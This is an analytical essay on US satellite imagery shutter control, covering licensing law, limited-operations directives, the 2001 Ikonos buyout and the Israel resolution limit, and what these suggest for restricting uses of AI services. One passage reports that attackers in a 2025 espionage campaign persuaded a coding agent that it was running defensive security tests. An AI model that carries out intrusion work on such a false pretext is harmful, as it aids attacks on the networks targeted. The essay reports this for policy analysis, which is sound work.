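# Lessons from satellite imagery shutter control for restricting uses of AI services

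## Controlling who may buy a service and what it may be used for

Shutter control is a government's power to make a satellite company temporarily stop collecting or releasing images of a given area. The United States has held this power over its private imaging satellites since 1992, when the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act set up the licences under which American companies launch satellites and sell their images. Like satellite operators, companies that sell access to AI models through the cloud keep the system that provides the service and can refuse a customer's next request. Whether a provider can enforce limits after a sale, and how much resellers in third countries weaken those limits, depends first on what the customer receives and what the provider keeps.

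### Goods and services

An advanced AI chip is a good, and the exporter has no say in what it computes once it has shipped, so most of the checking has to come before the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the main tool as comparing the customer's declared end use (what the product is finally used for) with the customer's actual line of business. US chip controls nonetheless rest on the assumption that someone can verify the end use and the end user (the person who finally uses the product) after the sale, and can detect diversion through third countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

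A downloaded model is even harder to control, because it is so easy to copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it on their own. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that the developer then loses control because it cannot take the files back if they turn out to be dangerous, and because the first recipients can pass them on. The developer also cannot publish just enough of the model for harmless uses. Microsoft researchers tried something similar with a chatbot called DialoGPT, releasing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot did not work without that code, but users who found a replacement online had all of it.

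A new satellite image and a call to a hosted model are both services. The provider does fresh work for each request, so it can refuse any of them. With a hosted model, the customer's software sends requests through an API, the interface to a system that runs on the provider's or a cloud company's machines. Shevlane compared this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, since the customer can use the model as a tool without getting the information needed to rebuild it. The developer can monitor requests, change the rules, withdraw a capability or block an account. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the move from export controls on machines and blueprints to controls on running models as a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships".

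Developers can keep some control over software and models they hand over to users. They can ship software that stops working when a licence key expires, and researchers have built models that perform well only with a secret key. Shevlane judged such locks less secure than keeping the model in the cloud, and they don't let the developer see what the user is doing. But the seller of an ordinary chip or an unlocked model file cannot disable it after the sale.

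Cutting off a service also leaves the customer with what it has already received. The *Master Content License Agreement* (2023) of Planet Labs, a satellite imaging company, requires a customer whose licence ends to destroy all copies of the company's images and to have an officer certify the destruction. If the customer keeps copies anyway, Planet Labs has a claim for breach of contract, but the clause does not get the images back. Customers with a "perpetual" licence, as defined in Planet Labs' *General Definitions* (2023), may keep the images after the contract ends, for their archives and for the kind of use they made of them during the contract.

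AI providers, like satellite imagery companies, lose control of their outputs once customers have them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assigns ownership of outputs to the customer in its commercial terms of August 2025, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Bedrock is its service for renting access to models from several developers.) A picture of a tank column may be useless two days later, so refusing the next picture hurts the customer at once, whereas a program that a model has written keeps working. A customer can even train a new model on the old one's outputs and stop needing the service. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models, and Planet forbids them to train models designed to replicate its images, but in both cases the customer already has the material.

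### Access and use

An access-based control restricts who may obtain a product or service, while a use-based control restricts what a customer may do with it after lawfully obtaining it. A seller can apply an access-based control before the sale, with a know-your-customer (KYC) check of the buyer's identity, ownership and sometimes purpose. The seller has to learn what the buyer does afterwards to apply a use-based control.

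Export law restricts both who may buy an item and what it may be used for, but mostly at the moment of transfer. Kolja Brockmann, writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, explains that states list controlled items by technical specification and add "catch-all" controls for unlisted ones. These apply when an item is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to a military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Although catch-all controls depend on how the item will be used, authorities enforce them by refusing access. Software in the public domain is generally exempt. Transfers of software and technical data are also much harder for authorities to detect than shipments of physical goods, and proving a violation can take a forensic audit.

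Private contracts mix the two kinds of rule, often within a sentence. Planet's 2023 agreement, since replaced by a 2026 version according to Planet Labs' *Licensing information*, bars customers from providing images to sanctioned territories or to parties on US government lists. The same clause bars use for nuclear purposes, rockets, unmanned aircraft or chemical and biological weapons, unless the law or a licence allows it. Another clause lets Planet suspend a customer if it has reason to believe the customer used the images to intentionally target civilians. Anthropic likewise binds its customers to both a usage policy and a list of supported countries. Shevlane's phrase "use controls" covers both who may use a system and why. In his example, a developer that does not want its language model making medical diagnoses vets applicants and rejects those who want it for that purpose. The developer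 is enforcing a rule about use by controlling access, which fails if an applicant lies.

Shutter control avoids the problem of monitoring use by restricting the collection and distribution of images instead. An insurer, a journalist or a navy planning an attack could use the same photograph of a harbour, and the satellite company does not see what they do with it. The company does see their orders, but the sample orders in Planet Labs' *Tasking API*, its guide for customers' programmers, contain coordinates and sometimes dates or a contract number, with no field for a purpose. A government that fears one use of a picture therefore has to set limits by place, time and recipient, which the operator can observe. Planet warns customers in its contract that it may have to stop collecting or distributing images "in certain areas for certain periods of time". Such a limit is easy to apply but very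 blunt, since it also denies the insurer and the journalist images of the harbour.

An AI provider sees more of the intended use than a satellite imagery seller does, because a request to a model usually describes at least part of the task. But the description may be false, and the provider does not see what the customer does with the answer. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operators persuaded the company's coding agent that it was carrying out defensive security tests.

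### How images and models reach the customer

A shutter control order that halts only new collection leaves archived images on sale. Bellingcat's *Planet Labs*, a guide for open-source investigators, explains that Planet photographs the whole world almost daily at a resolution of 3 metres and takes 50-centimetre images on request. The requested images enter an archive 0 to 30 days after capture, and other customers can then buy them. *Commercial Space Remote Sensing and Its Role in National Security* (2022), a CSIS brief by Todd Harrison and Matthew Strohmeyer, describes further ways for a government to buy: a subscription to the whole catalogue, a reserved share of a constellation's capacity, or a period of exclusivity before others may have the data.

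Images also reach users through resellers, companies that buy a service and sell it on. Under Planet Labs' *Partner Program Terms and Conditions* (2024), ordinary resellers supply named third parties, while "platform partners" make products from the images and distribute them to many users through their own software. A platform partner must bind each user to restrictions at least as protective as Planet's, and Planet reserves the right to enforce them directly. For new images, Planet Labs' *SkySat Tasking Orders* (2019) required anyone ordering for resale to supply the end user's name, company, address and telephone number, so that Planet could run compliance and government security checks. Planet therefore depended on resellers to identify end users accurately.

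A developer that sells customers direct access to a model gives them API keys, receives their requests and returns the answers. It can set rules by type of use, as OpenAI did with its early GPT-3 models. According to Shevlane, the company sorted proposed applications into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed and those it would judge case by case. Many direct customers are software companies whose own users never deal with the developer.

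When a developer sells its model through a cloud company, a second firm handles the customers' requests. On Bedrock, Anthropic sells Claude and the customer accepts Anthropic's terms, but the requests pass through Amazon's systems. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that for two recent Claude models AWS generally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, with a temporary exemption for some customers, and does not share the retained material with the developer. AWS therefore holds the stored evidence if a customer breaches Anthropic's usage policy, and AWS itself can suspend the customer. A post on AWS's public-sector blog describes the resulting protections as layers: the refusals the developer trained into the model, the developer's usage policy and the cloud company's own abuse detection.

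A reseller puts another party between the provider and the user. Anthropic's terms allow a customer to build Claude into products for its own users but forbid it to resell the service without approval. The customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, and Anthropic may ask it to verify its identity and how it uses the service. If the customer resells access anyway, the provider sees the reseller's account and the requests sent through it, but may not know who wrote them.

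### Six questions for each case

These arrangements differ enough that "can the provider enforce its limits?" has no single answer. Six narrower questions make the cases comparable.

1. Who decides on the limit? It may be a government, the provider or a large customer. In 2021 the National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency for spy satellites, drafted a contract clause under which its suppliers would permanently withhold images of a designated area from everyone but users the government approved. A purchasing contract would have done the work of a regulation.

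2. What triggers it? A place and a date are easy to verify, a customer's ownership less so. A clause that depends on the provider having "reason to believe" something about a customer's conduct needs evidence from somewhere.

3. Can the provider see the use? Planet may audit a customer's records up to twice a year on five business days' notice, though the consequences its contract spells out concern unpaid fees. A model provider may have the text of every request, or a cloud company may have it instead.

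4. Can the provider stop the use? It can refuse future work, but it cannot recall a delivered image or answer.

5. Can the buyer go elsewhere? Foreign availability is the extent to which a restricted buyer can get an equivalent from a supplier outside the restricting country's reach. CSIS noted that Washington can regulate only American companies and personnel, so a foreign operator may photograph a site that US companies must leave alone.

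6. Who reviews the decision? Contracts offer the customer little here. Planet's agreement provides that a halt ordered by its licensing authorities is no breach. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, accepts no liability for the resulting losses and sends disputes to arbitration.

Seeing the use, stopping it and the absence of a substitute must all hold before a limit on use prevents anything, so the three multiply. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a provider detects 80% of restricted use and cuts off 90% of what it detects, and 70% of those it cuts off find a substitute:

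0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.216, or about 22% prevented.

Out of 100 restricted uses, the provider detects 80 and ends 72. About 50 of those resume elsewhere and 22 do not. Perfect detection and enforcement would raise the share stopped from 22% to only 30%, while halving the share that finds a substitute, from 70% to 35%, would raise it to 47%. A supplier can end almost none of the restricted uses it detects on a chip it has already shipped, so the share stopped is close to zero. Shutter control brings detection and enforcement close to 100%, for new pictures from the companies it binds, by refusing every customer. Its success then depends almost entirely on what other suppliers will sell. The calculation leaves out the lawful customers that shutter control turns away and the people deterred by the prospect of detection.

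The sum is also too crude because it assumes that a substitute either fully replaces the original service or doesn't replace it at all. Woodward and Rogoyski report a July 2026 test in which British and American government evaluators had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. A buyer cut off from the American models would have lost a good deal of capability by switching to Kimi K3, but less than these figures suggest, because the evaluators had turned off the safeguards that ordinary customers of the American models face.

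The share of buyers with a substitute can also grow. The United States degraded the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

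## The US licensing power to stop satellite imaging, 1992 to 2026

The US government exercises shutter control through licensing. To get a licence to operate an imaging satellite, a company must accept the government's conditions, which for some satellites include a promise to stop taking or releasing pictures when ordered to. The formal order is called a limited-operations directive. The power dates from the early 1990s, when American companies had few rivals. In 2020 the Commerce Department exempted every satellite whose pictures a foreign supplier could match.

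### From the 1992 Act to the 2017 memorandum

There were no private imaging satellites in 1992, when Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, which forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to operate one without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Licensees must operate their satellites in a way that preserves national security and observes the country's international obligations. Under the Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Land Remote Sensing Policy* (2023), the Secretary of Defense determines what conditions national security requires, and the Secretary of State determines those that foreign policy requires. The Act does not mention an order to stop taking pictures in a crisis.

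President Clinton added the power to order limits on imaging in March 1994, in a policy meant mainly to let American companies sell detailed images abroad. Condition 7 of the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994) allowed the Secretary of Commerce to make a licensed company limit the collection or distribution of images when national security, international obligations or foreign policy "may be compromised". Other conditions made such an order workable by requiring the company to keep a year's record of what it had told its satellites to photograph, use government-approved encryption, and transmit its data in a format the government could use.

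Agencies disagreed about whether the 1992 Act let the Secretary of Commerce allow a company to carry on after Defense or State had determined that conditions were necessary. Samuel Berger of the National Security Council described the disagreement to Clinton in a memo that has since been declassified along with the policy. State and then Defense objected to the draft policy. The final version kept the decision with Commerce, in consultation with the other two departments, and added that Cabinet secretaries could appeal a disagreement to the President. The legal question was deliberately left open. The White House's public fact sheet, *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, included condition 7 but nothing about the dispute.

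The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department agency that handled the licences, wrote the policy into Part 960 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations in 2000. *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2000) required a company to be able to override, from US territory, any command sent by any of its ground stations. The company had to submit a plan for complying with limits on collection a year before launch, and inspectors would audit the company on site at least once a year. President Bush replaced the 1994 policy with the *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003), and NOAA revised Part 960 in 2006.

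A memorandum of understanding between the departments sets out the procedure for issuing a directive. They agreed on the first version by February 2000, and the current one dates from April 2017. It appears as an appendix to Part 960, and the regulation prevails if the two conflict.

### How a limited-operations directive works

Under the 2017 memorandum, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), a directive starts with the State or Defense Department. The Secretary of State can seek one to meet an international obligation or protect a foreign policy interest. The Secretary of Defense can seek one during a period of increased national security concern, after consulting the Director of National Intelligence and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officials from these bodies and from Commerce first try to agree on the limits.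 If they fail, they must leave enough time for the Secretary of Commerce to take the matter up personally with the other secretary. In urgent cases, the Secretary of State or Defense can skip the consultation.

That secretary then decides on the limits and sends Commerce a determination describing the interest at risk. Nobody below a secretary or acting secretary may make this decision. Commerce must notify the companies immediately. The Secretary of Commerce made the decision under the 1994 policy, but now passes on the other secretary's decision.

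The Secretary of Commerce must impose the limits even if he or she thinks they are inappropriate, but can at the same time raise objections with the other secretary and the President's national security and science advisers. The national security adviser may then bring the Cabinet members together or, if they cannot agree, refer the dispute to the President. The memorandum calls for "all efforts" to settle the dispute within seven working days, and the limits stay in force in the meantime.

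Disputes over licences, by contrast, can rise from a committee of officials to assistant secretaries, under secretaries, Cabinet members and finally the President. The Commerce Department delays the licence while the dispute continues.

The memorandum calls for limits to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. Officials must also consider alternatives to a ban, such as delaying the images, reducing their quality or narrowing the satellite's field of view. A short delay may be enough when the concern is troop movements. But neither the memorandum nor the regulation sets a maximum area or number of days. The memorandum creates no legal rights, so a company cannot sue on the ground that an order breached the "smallest area" standard.

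A directive can cover the release of images as well as their collection, so it can stop a company from releasing images already in its archive. But it binds only the licensee, and customers keep the copies they already have.

Before any order arrives, the company must be able to encrypt its satellite commands and the data named in a directive, with keys of at least 256 bits, and to prevent and detect unauthorised access. It must also give Commerce the names of two contacts. Inspectors must normally give at least 48 hours' notice, but during a directive they can demand immediate access to any part of the system. According to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the explanation published with the current rule, inspectors may also ask the company at other times to demonstrate how it would respond to an order.

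A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 under the Act, and each day counts as a separate violation. At that rate, ignoring a two-week order would cost at most $140,000, which a company with an eager customer might pay. The more serious threat is losing the business, because the Secretary of Commerce can ask a federal district court to suspend or terminate the licence and to halt operations at once.

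Companies that obey a directive are unlikely to be compensated. The Act allows the government to reimburse some costs of technical changes it requires for national security, but not lost profits, and it has no provision for sales lost while a directive is in force.

No judge has to approve a limited-operations directive in advance, and a company probably could not get one reviewed afterwards. The regulation lists six kinds of decision that a company can appeal within Commerce and then take to court. The list includes the refusal of a licence, the classification of a satellite and "the imposition of a license condition", but it does not name limited-operations directives. A company could argue that a directive is a licence condition. But the regulation also bars appeals to the extent that they involve military or foreign affairs, as an appeal against a directive nearly always would.

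A company would have a clearer route to court if it disobeyed and then contested the penalty, since the Act guarantees a hearing and judicial review of penalties. Few companies would risk their licence to do this. Even a successful appeal would probably come too late to matter, because the images would be old by then.

### Which satellites must obey

By 2020 Commerce had concluded that many of its restrictions no longer worked. In 2006 NOAA counted 25 US licences and roughly 29 foreign systems. In 2020 there were 73 US licences, and foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 systems since 2006. American radar satellite operators, whose satellites can capture images through cloud and at night, could not sell images with detail finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold images at 0.24 metres. The agency acknowledged that its restrictions might have encouraged this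 competition, and that some operators had set up abroad to avoid them.

Commerce first proposed to keep sorting satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule instead sorts satellites by foreign availability:

- Tier 1 satellites can collect data substantially the same as data already available from a source that Commerce does not license, such as a foreign company.
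- Tier 2 satellites can collect data substantially the same as data available only from other US licensees.
- Tier 3 satellites can collect data that nobody else makes available.

The regulation's licence conditions require Tier 2 and Tier 3 licensees, but not Tier 1 licensees, to obey limited-operations directives, though summaries of the rule disagree about which tiers are covered. NOAA explained in 2020 that it left out Tier 1 because a directive to American companies would be less effective if foreign satellites could go on producing the same data.

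The government also cannot use the Act's general duty to preserve national security to get around the exemption. Every licence contains that duty, but the regulation limits it to what the licence's other conditions require. After issuing a licence, Commerce can add conditions only if the company asks for a change to the licence or the department is enforcing the rules against the company.

Under the test, data is "available" only if someone other than a government can readily and consistently get it, and "substantially the same" only if it is a market substitute, based on factors such as its resolution, how often the satellite returns and any restrictions a foreign government imposes. The test therefore requires more than a foreign satellite that can photograph the same place. The result of a similar test for AI would depend heavily on the task. Kimi K3 might well count as a substitute for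 the leading American models in translating documents, but would hardly count as one in a cyberattack.

Defense and State can contest a satellite's classification through the same committees that settle licence disputes. Once the classification is settled, the satellite can move only to a lower-numbered tier, with fewer obligations, unless the company asks for a change that moves it up. The government's power over a satellite can therefore shrink as foreign companies improve, but if a foreign supplier went out of business, Commerce could not put the competing American satellite back under shutter control.

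### A radar satellite in each tier

Suppose an American company plans a radar satellite. A foreign company already sells images with 0.24-metre detail, one other American company sells them at 0.16 metres, and nobody sells anything finer. The satellites are otherwise alike. The Secretary of Defense wants no pictures of a certain port for two weeks. This market is invented, but the legal consequences follow from the rule.

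| Finest detail of the new satellite | Who already sells the equivalent | Tier | What the government could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 metres | A foreign company | 1 | No directive. It could only ask the company to stop, or pay it to. |
| 0.16 metres | Only another US licensee | 2 | A halt to collecting or releasing images of the port |
| 0.10 metres | Nobody | 3 | The same halt, plus temporary limits on the satellite's new capability |

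In the Tier 2 case, the foreign company can keep selling its 0.24-metre pictures of the port, so the directive denies buyers only the additional detail. That detail might matter to someone trying to identify equipment on a deck, but it would make no difference to someone counting ships. The American company could still lose all its sales of images of the port, because the duty to obey applies to the whole satellite and would stop it from selling even pictures as coarse as its competitor's. The tier shows whether a foreign supplier offers an equivalent product, not whether an inferior one would be good enough for the use the government fears.

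The temporary limits on a Tier 3 satellite serve another purpose, which is to give the government time to protect itself against a new capability that will probably spread abroad. For instance, Commerce might bar the company from selling images finer than 0.16 metres anywhere in the world. The Secretaries of Defense and State have 21 days to propose such limits while Commerce reviews the application. Commerce must aim for the least restrictive version, and consider whether the risk is "specific and compelling" and whether the government could deal with it another way. But it must accept the judgement of Defense or State on those points as final.

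A temporary limit can last until one year after the government first has data good enough to evaluate the satellite. The year starts when the company delivers such data or when Defense or State gets comparable data elsewhere, whichever comes first. If the radar company delivered its first such data on 1 March 2027, the limit would expire by 1 March 2028. Commerce could extend it twice, by up to a year each time, to 1 March 2030. The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State must personally request any further extension. The duty to obey directives lasts as long as the satellite stays in Tier 2 or Tier 3.

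### The licensing office since 2020

The three-year limit had a practical effect in 2023, when the licensing office lifted restrictions that had kept companies from offering the public their full capabilities, as reported in Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies*. The article included a radar image released by the company Umbra with a resolution of 16 centimetres. Three years earlier, American radar companies had been limited to 50 centimetres.

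The office, by then a division of the Office of Space Commerce, lost staff in the government cuts of 2025. It still has only seven days to decide whether an application is complete, another seven to assign a tier, and 60 to grant or refuse the licence. If it misses the last deadline, the company can ask for the licence, and the office must grant it within three days unless it has specific, credible evidence that the company will break the rules or the two agree on more time. A staff shortage is therefore more likely to reduce scrutiny of new satellites than to create a long queue of applications.

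The cuts probably matter less for issuing a directive, since Defense or State makes the decision and Commerce only has to notify the companies. But Commerce needs inspectors to check that companies are ready for an order and obey it, and to track what foreign companies sell, which the tiers depend on. Outsiders also have less information about how the office is coping, because its legal duty to give Congress an annual list of late and refused applications expired in September 2020.

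The 2020 rule was still in force in August 2026. That March, the department had proposed a new system for authorising activities such as servicing satellites and manufacturing in orbit. The Office of Space Commerce's *Space Commerce Certification* (2026) excludes imaging satellites from the proposal because they already have a regulator.

### The First Amendment objection

News organisations use satellite images to check what governments say about wars, and an order to withhold images can keep a story from appearing. Critics call such an order a prior restraint, meaning one that prevents publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government argued that publication would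 harm national security.

Some commenters on the 2000 regulations argued that shutter control raised this problem and therefore needed tighter standards. Some also wanted a court to review any order before it took effect. NOAA replied that the regulations struck "an appropriate balance" and pointed to the memorandum's promises that officials would decide at the highest level and restrict imaging over the smallest area and for the shortest time possible. These promises covered how the executive branch would use its power but did not provide for court review, and the current memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce them.

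A better reply is that a directive binds the licensee, not publishers. The satellite company accepted this condition when it took its licence, and a newspaper that already has a picture of the port can still print it. The order also applies to a place and a period, regardless of what a journalist wants to report. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a case about travel to Cuba, the Supreme Court held that the right to publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. That makes an order to stop taking pictures fairly easy to defend.

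An order to withhold pictures a company has already taken is harder to defend. A satellite company's business is distributing information, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of pharmacy records, the Supreme Court treated creating and distributing information as speech. Courts have also limited the government's power to make a licence conditional on giving up free speech. And the distinction between restricting a licensee and restricting a publisher makes little difference to a newspaper that cannot buy the images elsewhere. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, much of the satellite imagery behind early reporting on the 2026 Iran war came from one company, Planet Labs.

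The 2020 rule strengthens this objection in one respect. It exempts satellites with foreign equivalents, which confines directives to cases where they are more likely to work. In those cases, journalists also cannot get an equivalent picture from a foreign company, which a court would consider when weighing the harm to the press.

As of May 2026, the government had never formally invoked the power, so no court has had a directive to rule on. Planet Labs began withholding images of Iran and the surrounding region in the spring of 2026 to comply with a government request, according to *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). SatNews (2026) called the measure a "directive", but the two are legally different. A request needs no decision by a Cabinet secretary, and a company can refuse it without penalty. A company that agrees to a request has no order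 to challenge in court.

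## Afghanistan in 2001 and the limit on images of Israel

The US government has also restricted satellite images without a limited-operations directive, by buying them and by limiting their sharpness. In October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency paid for exclusive rights to the best commercial images of Afghanistan. In 1996, Congress barred American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from foreign companies.

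### The Ikonos purchase

In 2001 Ikonos was the only commercial satellite selling images with 1-metre detail, enough to count the cars in a car park and tell pickups from saloons. UPI (2001) reported that its owner, Space Imaging of Colorado, had accepted shutter control when it launched the satellite in 1999. Instead of using that power, the government relied on an agreement between Space Imaging and the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), which took effect on 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes on Afghanistan began.

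AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists, published the fullest account of the terms in *Commercial Imagery Aids Afghanistan Operations*. Under a contract worth more than $1.9 million, the company promised that it would "not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" Ikonos images of the region to anyone else. The exclusivity applied retroactively to images taken since 11 September. NIMA paid $20 per square kilometre for the images it received, and could share them with coalition forces and aid organisations. The two sides could renew the agreement each month. Patterson (2001) reported in *For Their Eyes Only* that the agreement also covered a second, undisclosed country.

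Lumpkin (2001), in *Military buys exclusive rights to commercial satellite's pictures of war zone*, added that the government had paid for all of Ikonos's time over the area, so nobody else could order a picture of it. That would have shut out even Space Imaging's own franchises in Dubai, Ankara and Athens, which were equipped to receive images of Afghanistan directly from the satellite, according to Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*.

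NIMA renewed the deal on 5 November and set 5 January 2002 as the earliest date the public might see the images. UPI reported a minimum order of 10,000 square kilometres, which at $20 each comes to only $200,000. But UPI put the total for the first month at more than $1 million, while The Nation's *Their Spy in the Sky* gave a price of at least $2 million a month.

Much of this was an ordinary bulk order. Space Imaging's chief executive, John Copple, told AFCEA that his company had started the talks and that the two sides had been discussing a volume discount since August. Commercial images were useful to the Pentagon because they were unclassified, so it could share them with new allies without revealing what its spy satellites could do. The exclusive rights, which it did not need for sharing, kept the pictures from the Taliban and hid where the American military was looking. Lumpkin pointed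 out that a series of pictures of Kandahar airfield on the company's website could have given away military plans.

The exclusive contract also kept the pictures from journalists, who had been buying them for $500 each, according to RCFP's *U.S. military takes over satellite photos of Afghanistan* (2001). Steven Aftergood, a secrecy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the public now depended on the Pentagon alone for assessments of bomb damage. Reporters Without Borders called the contract "disguised censorship" in a letter to the Secretary of Defense.

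Journalists stood to lose images they could use to check Pentagon footage. Early in the war, the Pentagon released video of an air strike on military jets at Kabul airport. Tim Brown, an analyst at GlobalSecurity.org, found an Ikonos image from 18 months earlier that showed the same planes in the same positions, and concluded that the targets were three derelict cargo aircraft. The exclusivity did not cover images that old.

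More seriously, the Guardian's Duncan Campbell reported that the government had backdated the purchase, having decided on it around 10 October, soon after news organisations tried to buy images of Daruta, where bombing had reportedly killed many civilians. Copple's account of talks going back to August is evidence that Daruta did not prompt the deal, but it does not show when the parties signed.

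### Why there was nothing to challenge

A shutter control order would probably have ended up in court. According to Nieman Reports, the Radio-Television News Directors Association had promised to challenge the first one. In *The Remote Sensing Revolution Threat*, Townsend (2021) expects news organisations, rather than the satellite company, to bring any such lawsuit.

Because the government had bought the pictures, news organisations had no order to challenge in court. Space Imaging had agreed to the terms and described the deal as "a sound business transaction", and a newspaper has no general right to make a private company sell to it. News organisations could still have argued that the government bought the pictures to suppress them. But NIMA was using the pictures, and to rule for the news organisations a court would have had to treat a willing sale as censorship.

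A purchase also avoids the rules for issuing a directive, including the requirement that a Cabinet secretary make the decision. The writer Ernest Miller called the deal shutter control outside the regulations. That seems a fair description of its effect, but it does not make the contract unlawful.

### What a buyout costs with many suppliers

The purchase worked because almost nobody else had comparable images for sale. The French government had forbidden Spot Image to sell its 10-metre images of Afghanistan, according to FlightGlobal. ImageSat, a company partly owned by Israel's state aircraft manufacturer, was still selling images with 2.5- to 3-metre detail, but only about two weeks after taking them. The Ikonos monopoly was about to end, however, because another American company, DigitalGlobe, had launched its sharper QuickBird satellite on 18 October and expected to have it ready by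 mid-January.

By 2017 the foreign satellite industry had grown. Vedda's *Updating National Policy on Commercial Remote Sensing* (2017) listed satellites from twelve foreign countries, already launched or planned, with 1-metre detail or better. He attributed part of this growth to strict American export controls, which had led other governments to invest in their own technology.

In 2020 the Commerce Department counted twelve foreign companies that operated satellites sharper than 2 metres. If the Pentagon repeated the Ikonos deal with all twelve at $2 million a month each, one region would cost $24 million a month, or $288 million a year. The Pentagon could afford that, since Townsend puts a single US government contract with the satellite company Maxar at $300 million a year.

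Getting every company to sign would be harder. Each contract is worth little while another company is still selling images, so the last company to sign could demand almost as much as the whole blackout is worth to the Pentagon. A company in an unfriendly country might refuse at any price. Diplomacy would also have to cover every supplier. During the Gulf War, a United Nations embargo kept Iraq from getting satellite images, but Spot was the only foreign supplier that mattered and France was an ally. Townsend doubts that the United States could repeat that success.

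Pressuring an American supplier costs the US government less than buying from it. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, reported that the Trump administration was pressuring satellite companies that year. Buying out AI services would face another obstacle, because once a developer has published an open-weight model, there is no seller to pay.

### The limit on images of Israel

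Congress set a permanent limit on images of Israel. Zerbini and Fradley, in *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, trace it to Israeli alarm over two events. In 1994 the American company Eyeglass planned a ground station in Riyadh that would have given Saudi Arabia detailed images of the whole Middle East. After months of Israeli lobbying and letters from members of Congress, Eyeglass promised not to photograph Israel. On 25 June 1996, an Israeli newspaper printed a declassified American spy photograph of the Dimona nuclear reactor on its front page. Senator Jon Kyl introduced his amendment the next day, and Congress included a version limited to Israel in the defence authorisation act for 1997.

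The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment allows US agencies to license images of Israel only if the images are "no more detailed or precise" than those "available from commercial sources". A second clause applies the same test to declassifying spy photographs. NOAA interprets "commercial sources" as foreign companies, since the purpose is to decide what American companies may sell.

Unlike a directive, the amendment can apply without a crisis and has no end date. American companies can still sell pictures of Israel if they first blur them to the permitted level. Regulators also applied the limit to the Palestinian territories, though the text mentions only Israel. The United States does not give its own territory this protection, as the satellite imagery analyst Matt Korda told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023).

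Congress let the Commerce Department set the resolution limit for images of Israel. In November 1996 NOAA considered 1 metre acceptable because it judged Russia's 2-metre film images to be as good as 1-metre digital ones. But in July 1998 the State and Commerce Departments decided that nobody abroad reliably sold 1-metre images, and the limit became 2 metres. The operator of the Ikonos satellite was soon selling images of the rest of the world at 0.82 metres.

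### Eight years behind the market

In 2006 NOAA committed to reviewing the foreign supply of images at least once a year and publishing the results. Zerbini and Fradley found only a brief mention of a review in 2007, which changed nothing. The European company Airbus began selling half-metre images from its Pléiades satellites in 2012, and by 2017 these covered all of Israel and the Palestinian territories. South Korea's Kompsat-3A satellite, launched in 2015, recorded images at 0.55 metres, and processing sharpened them to 0.4 metres.

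American regulators relaxed their limits elsewhere but kept the limit for Israel at 2 metres. They allowed DigitalGlobe to sell images of other places as sharp as 0.25 metres once its WorldView-3 satellite had been in orbit for six months, according to Defense Daily's *Commerce Department Relaxes Satellite Imagery Resolution Restrictions, DigitalGlobe Says*.

The archaeologists Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley pressed for a change. They worked at Oxford on a project that used satellite images to monitor ancient sites, and 2-metre images were too coarse to show looters' pits. In 2017 they tried to buy Pléiades images of the Palestinian territories from two American resellers. One refused and later agreed. The other insisted that it could not sell Pléiades images sharper than 2 metres, but offered even sharper Korean images of the same area. Neither had a legal reason to refuse, because the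 limit binds licensed satellite operators, not resellers, as Brothers (2020) explained in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*.

NOAA began a review in 2017 and decided in October 2018 to keep the limit. In its *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* (2018), it acknowledged that foreign satellites were taking sharper pictures, but found that very few of those pictures were for sale. Customers had to apply for them, and licence terms often stopped buyers from sharing them. These obstacles mattered to anyone who wanted to publish the images, but not to buyers who only wanted to view them.

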